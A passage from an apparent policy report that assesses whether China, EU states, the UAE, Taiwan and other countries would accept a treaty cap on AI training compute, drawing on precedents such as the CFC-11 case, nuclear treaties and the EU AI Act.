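Chinese companies have much less power to block a treaty than American companies do. In November 2020 regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group's stock market listing two days before trading was due to start. In 2021 the government banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects, which destroyed most of a large industry. But officials relaxed their campaign against technology companies when growth slowed, and AI is now a priority for growth. In 2025 the government set a target of more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027.

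A limit's effect on Chinese developers would depend on its details. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, with roughly 3×10²⁴ FLOP. That is three times the ceiling in the draft by Scher and colleagues, but only about a thirtieth of the 10²⁶ threshold in California's law. Chinese developers have since trained larger models, but export controls still leave them short of chips. A cap near the current frontier would therefore restrict American companies first and let Chinese ones catch up. A cap far below the frontier could instead keep Chinese companies behind, if American companies kept using the larger models they had already trained.

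A ban on publishing powerful models would be especially damaging to China. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot let anyone download many of their models, which is part of how Beijing courts other countries, as Roytburg notes. Nobody can take back a model once people have downloaded it, so a treaty might well restrict such releases.

*A Narrow Path*, a proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, would ban the most dangerous AI for 20 years and have independent national regulators license large models. One critic argues that Chinese regulators can't be independent of the party. They can be very strict when leaders want them to be, as with Ant Group, and lenient when priorities change. The critic suggests requiring regulators to be competent and open instead, as in civil nuclear power, where Chinese agencies work under party control but international inspectors also visit.

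Local government is another weak point. Officials gain from growth and investment, and provinces such as Guizhou have attracted many data centres. During an anti-smog campaign that began in 2013, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported pollution and disabled monitors, until Beijing sent its own inspectors. A province could protect a favoured AI company in the same way. The critic proposes using the party committees inside companies to enforce the rules. That could work against a cheating company or province, but not if the party's leaders had ordered the violation.

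### The banned gas from eastern China

China's record on CFCs shows how Beijing responds when its own companies break a treaty. China officially ended CFC production in 2007. In 2018 Stephen Montzka, an American government scientist, and colleagues reported that annual global emissions of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes after 2012. No government had reported any new production.

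A year later Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced much of the increase using air measurements from South Korea and Japan. Eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, give or take about 3,000 tonnes. Most of the extra emissions came from around Shandong and Hebei. Eastern China's increase accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase, but the stations could not detect emissions from many other parts of the world.

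The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already found 18 companies in ten provinces that admitted using CFC-11. The Chinese government inspected more than a thousand foam companies in 2018 and reported finding the gas at only ten, too few to explain the measured emissions. It also shut illegal production sites, and a court later jailed the head of a company that had bought CFC-11. Sunyoung Park and colleagues estimated in 2021 that emissions from eastern China had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, slightly below their level before the increase. They thought prompt reporting by scientists and action in China had probably helped.

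The case is fairly encouraging because the violation ended soon after it became public. But it had gone on for about five years, and foreigners discovered it. Beijing also had little reason to defend the companies, since legal substitutes existed and the gas had no military value. A secret AI training run, by contrast, might last only a few months and give China's armed forces something they wanted.

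### What Chinese officials say about AI limits

China's government calls for global rules on AI but has not proposed a limit on compute or model capability. Its *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, which the Foreign Ministry published in July 2025, supports risk assessments, safety testing and stricter management for riskier systems, with the United Nations as the main channel. The plan also calls on countries to build data centres and computing power faster and to help poorer countries get access to them. These goals are compatible with a cap that only the largest developers could reach, but not with strict licensing of small clusters.

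In its November 2025 policy paper on arms control, the Chinese government promised not to take part in an AI arms race and said that weapons using AI must remain under human control. It also opposed technology barriers, meaning restrictions like the American chip controls.

Since then, officials have used the phrase about human control more widely. According to China's account of the September talks in Washington, Xi told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026). A month later Foreign Minister Wang Yi said they should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts*, 2026). In November Xi again called for cooperation on safety, while Trump rejected global regulation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).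 None of these statements specifies how to judge whether a system is under control, or what China would give up to keep it there.

Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer generative AI to the public to follow rules on content and training data, and many must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. This gives officials experience of checking models before release, which the conditional treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues would require. But the checks focus on models' public output, especially about politics, and the 2023 rules exempt systems that a company uses only for research. A developer could therefore train a very dangerous model without breaking these rules, as long as it kept the model private.

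### The case against acceptance, and the case for it

American experts have often concluded that China sees no value in limits on its own forces. *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019) quotes Frank Klotz, a nuclear official under Obama, who said China did not appear "the least bit interested" in formal talks on reducing its nuclear weapons. China has signed treaties that limit its forces, such as the test ban and the chemical weapons treaty, but it has never joined negotiations to reduce its nuclear arsenal.

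China's conditions for joining nuclear arms talks have also changed. In the early 1980s it said it would consider talks once the United States and the Soviet Union had halved their arsenals. By 1988 it wanted "drastic" reductions. The United States and Russia have since cut their stockpiles by far more than half, and China still says it will join when conditions are right. If it treated AI the same way, it would ask the United States to limit itself first and might then ask for more.

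Secrecy is another obstacle. Chinese officers have traditionally believed that a weaker country deters its enemies partly by hiding its capabilities. Inspectors who counted China's chips might reveal how few its army had. Chinese leaders also have good reason to doubt American promises. The 2025 paper criticizes the United States, which it calls only "a certain country", for leaving two missile treaties.

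A cap could also benefit China, which is still behind in AI, by stopping the United States from pulling further ahead. Similarly, unrestricted nuclear testing would have favoured the country with the most money and the best laboratories. The party has reason to fear AI that nobody can control, because it does not tolerate independent centres of power. If the leadership agreed to a cap, it could impose one on Chinese companies faster than Congress could on American ones. China has decades of experience with foreign inspectors in its factories.

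Beijing risks little by calling for global rules while Washington refuses them, so its sincerity is hard to judge. But its rhetoric has constrained it before. China had demanded nuclear disarmament for decades, so by 1996 it could not easily reject a test ban that most developing countries wanted. Gill and Medeiros conclude that China is much less cooperative without international consensus or pressure. China would find a US-proposed cap much harder to refuse if it had wide support from developing countries.

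## Whose consent matters besides that of the United States and China?

A cap that bound only the United States and China would cover most of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates, mainly from customs records, that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) puts the American share at 78 percent in the first half of 2026. The two countries also account for nearly all the estimated compute behind the frontier models that Poleg charts.

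All other states share the remaining 18 percent, but some of them make the chips, and others could host developers who wanted to escape a cap. Scher and colleagues expect that states with "specific leverage over AI development" might eventually join the council that would run the proposed agreement.

### Chipmakers, hosts and would-be developers

The next table lists the main candidates. Its chip figures come from Closelooknet's *Who Owns the AI Chip Buildout?* (2026), an unsigned market analysis, so they are rough. The data centre figures come from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which relies on announcements, and companies often announce more than they build.

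| Place | Position in AI | Why a limit would need it |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Makes about 92 percent of leading-edge chips | Knows who buys them |
| South Korea | Makes about 88 percent of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need | Could supply an outsider's chipmakers |
| Japan | Makes over 90 percent of photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings that chip factories use | Could supply an outsider's chipmakers |
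| Netherlands | Makes every extreme ultraviolet lithography machine | Could equip an outsider's chipmakers |
| United Arab Emirates | 5 gigawatts of announced data centres | Could host very large training runs |
| Saudi Arabia | 3.5 gigawatts announced | Could host very large training runs |
| India | 5 gigawatts announced | Wants its own models |
| France | May hold 37 percent of Europe's compute by 2031 | Has its own developer, Mistral |

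Taiwan's consent probably matters most. The leading AI chips depend on the most advanced wafers and packaging from one Taiwanese company, TSMC (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Components*). Inspectors with access to TSMC's sales records could track most new AI chips from the factory, which would be far easier than finding them later.

Most governments don't recognise Taiwan as a state, so it could not simply ratify a treaty, and China would object if it tried. Nuclear inspections offer a way around this. Taiwan doesn't belong to the International Atomic Energy Agency, yet the agency inspects its reactors under an arrangement that includes the United States. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) is similarly practical in including Taiwan because it makes and enforces its own AI rules.

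The consent of the Gulf states matters because of the data centers they plan to build. At the efficiency of H100 chips, data centers drawing 5 gigawatts could perform nearly 10²⁸ operations in 30 days, about ten thousand times the ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose. A single host country outside the treaty could therefore defeat it.

Hosting a data centre doesn't give a government full control over it. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Congress could order them to obey a cap everywhere, but the host government would still decide whether foreign inspectors could enter the site. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) similarly distinguishes between the countries where firms are headquartered and those where they operate. Britain has only partial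 control over its best-known AI developer, Google DeepMind, which works from London but belongs to a Californian company.

Countries that chips pass through could also undermine a treaty. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Mismatched customs records don't prove smuggling, but Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

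India and Russia would both complicate an agreement. India stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in protest at its exception for five nuclear powers. It would probably object on the same grounds to a cap that let American and Chinese companies keep larger models than Indian companies could build. Russia is far behind in AI, but it can veto any attempt to impose a limit through the UN Security Council.

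### The Council of Europe's AI convention

Governments have already negotiated one binding treaty on AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature on 5 September 2024.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI (2024) requires each party to keep public bodies' use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. People whose rights an AI system significantly affects must be able to get enough information to contest its decisions, and to complain to an authority. Governments must also assess risks and consider banning some uses, but they don't have to ban any. For private companies, a government can apply the same principles or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second.

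The convention has wide exemptions. It doesn't cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also leaves out most research on systems that are not yet available for use, so it would not apply to a typical training run, however large.

The European Union is the only party to the Council of Europe's AI convention, which it ratified on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, current in late October, lists 20 signatory states, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Canada and Israel, none of which has ratified. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, so it still needs four more.

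Most of the signatories are democracies, but this is weak support for the finding that democracies accept more treaties, because only Council of Europe members and countries that had helped negotiate the text could sign it. China, India and the United Arab Emirates could not, and the Council had expelled Russia in 2022. The members outside the EU offer a slightly fairer test. Fifteen of these 19 states have signed, and the other four are Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Turkey. Azerbaijan and Turkey are among the least democratic members, but Monaco is not, and four cases are too few to show much.

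The ratification record is harder to reconcile with the research. States tend to join treaties that require little of them, and this one requires little, yet after two years no state had ratified it. A busy government may also see little urgency in ratifying a treaty that changes little. Ratification rules don't seem to be the main obstacle everywhere. A British government can usually ratify a treaty unless Parliament objects within 21 sitting days, although it normally changes any conflicting laws first. The delay does fit the study of 52 multilateral treaties, which found that helping to negotiate a text did not speed up ratification.

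The EU was unusually well placed to go first because it already had a law on AI, the AI Act. It declared that it would apply the convention to private companies through that law, so ratification required little new from those companies.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is a harder test of whether states will accept limits because it binds companies directly and can cost them money. A developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, and take steps to make the model safe and secure. A model above this threshold is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and the Commission can change the threshold as technology improves (the European Commission's *Article 51*).

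Some governments resisted even these duties, although they set no ceiling on compute. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy said they preferred "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for the models that other products run on, according to the Inquirer's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). In mid-2025 Poland suggested pausing the AI Act's implementation, and the Czech Republic wanted to delay it by at least two years (IAPP, *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*). The heads of more than 40 European companies, including ASML, Philips, Siemens and Mistral, also asked for a two-year "clock-stop" (Euronews, 2025).

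The Commission refused at first, but a year later the EU passed an amending law, known as the Omnibus, that gave the companies part of what they wanted.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | The first bans on particular uses apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models begin |
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus takes effect |
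| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gains the power to enforce the model duties |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit begin, 16 months late |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products begin |

The member governments presented the Omnibus as a step towards "a more competitive European Union", according to the EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*. But the EU also added a ban on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, and gave its AI Office a larger role in enforcement (Orrick's *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

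The delay did not apply to the rules that depend on the compute threshold. One likely reason is that the threshold mainly affects a few large developers, most of them American, whereas the high-risk rules affect employers, banks and manufacturers all over Europe. Governments tend to favour limits that restrict others, as Risse found for arms control. The decision not to delay the threshold rules is therefore only modest evidence that Europe would accept a cap on its own developers.

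Enforcement is at an early stage. The European Commission can now examine models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

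The Commission's model evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the new powers took effect, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The Commission also depends heavily on what companies disclose. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. National governments have been slow too. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission which office would be their contact point, although the deadline had passed the previous August. Klomp's distinction between having a law and enforcing it therefore applies to rich democracies too.

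### France, the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates

France has the most obvious domestic reason to resist a cap, because Mistral is Europe's best-known developer of large models. Mistral also has good political connections, including Cédric O, the French minister for digital affairs until 2022, who became one of its advisers. France, Germany and Italy together hold nearly half of the EU's population and would have needed only one more country to block the AI Act, but they dropped their opposition, and all 27 governments endorsed the text in February 2024. The Act's threshold for stricter rules on general-purpose models was probably above any model that Mistral had released when negotiators settled on it.

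France accepted a ban on nuclear tests only after it had finished the tests it wanted. It stopped testing in January 1996 and ratified the test ban treaty in 1998. On that precedent, France would be more likely to accept an AI cap that left Mistral room to catch up than one that kept the company behind its American rivals. If Europe 2031's forecast is right, France will also have far more data centres to protect by 2031.

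A French president needs the approval of a simple majority in parliament to ratify a treaty that changes the law. For civilian AI, the EU might ratify on behalf of all its members, as it did with the Council of Europe convention. France could then be outvoted if too few governments shared its objections. Defence remains a national responsibility, so a cap that covered military models would probably need separate votes in France and the other member states.

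The Netherlands has an interest in protecting ASML, which makes chipmaking machines and trains no frontier models. A cap would not forbid ASML to sell anything, but its customers would buy fewer machines if demand for AI chips fell. ASML also became Mistral's largest shareholder in September 2025, so it now has a stake in an AI developer. Still, it would have time to adjust, since chipmakers also need its machines to make chips for phones and ordinary computers.

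Dutch institutions pose few obstacles. A treaty can pass without a vote unless either chamber, or a fifth of the members of either, asks for one within 30 days. Research also suggests that countries with proportional representation, such as the Netherlands, tend to be more willing to make international agreements than countries with majoritarian elections. The government has already restricted ASML's exports under American pressure. It would probably follow the rest of the EU into a treaty, and would care most about whether competing equipment makers faced the same rules.

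In the United Arab Emirates, the rulers of the seven emirates ratify treaties by decree, and voters cannot remove them. Tahnoun bin Zayed, the national security adviser and the president's brother, chairs the AI company G42 and MGX, a state-backed fund that invests in AI. A binding limit on AI would have almost no independent opponents there, because the people who would lose money are close to the people who would decide. It would also lack independent supporters, and outsiders would struggle to find out whether the government was enforcing it.

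The UAE has accepted a strict technological limit before. In a 2009 agreement with the United States, it promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, both of which can produce material for a bomb, and gained access to American nuclear technology. The UAE had no enrichment plants to close, so it gave up much less than a country building 5 gigawatts of data centres would under an AI cap. The agreement also lets it seek new terms if the United States offers a neighbour a better deal. The UAE would probably want Saudi Arabia to accept the same limit on AI.

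### Where a great power would decide

In the UAE, American pressure would probably outweigh domestic conditions. The Emirati AI company G42 removed Chinese equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. The country also has no good alternative to American chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip maker, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. If the United States and China both backed a cap, a Gulf state that refused would have nobody to supply chips for its data centres.

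Taiwan, South Korea and Japan rely on the United States for defence, chip designs and customers. American pressure helped to end Taiwan's and South Korea's nuclear weapons programmes, so it would probably work for a compute cap too. Their industries would still bargain over the terms. In early 2026, Taiwan's exports were 62 percent higher than a year earlier and South Korea's were 105 percent higher, a boom that a strict cap could end (Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds*).

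American pressure could just as easily keep these states out of a treaty. The EU has been seeking a global pact on AI and, according to Uuk, hopes that Democratic victories in Congress will make one easier to reach. But a government that depends on the United States for chips and protection is unlikely to join a European treaty that the American president opposes.

India would be the hardest to pressure. It tested nuclear weapons in 1998 knowing sanctions would follow. Washington could threaten to withhold chips, but it also wants India as a partner against China. Indian leaders would be more likely to agree if the cap applied equally to everyone, or if it came with a guaranteed supply of chips and access to the best models.
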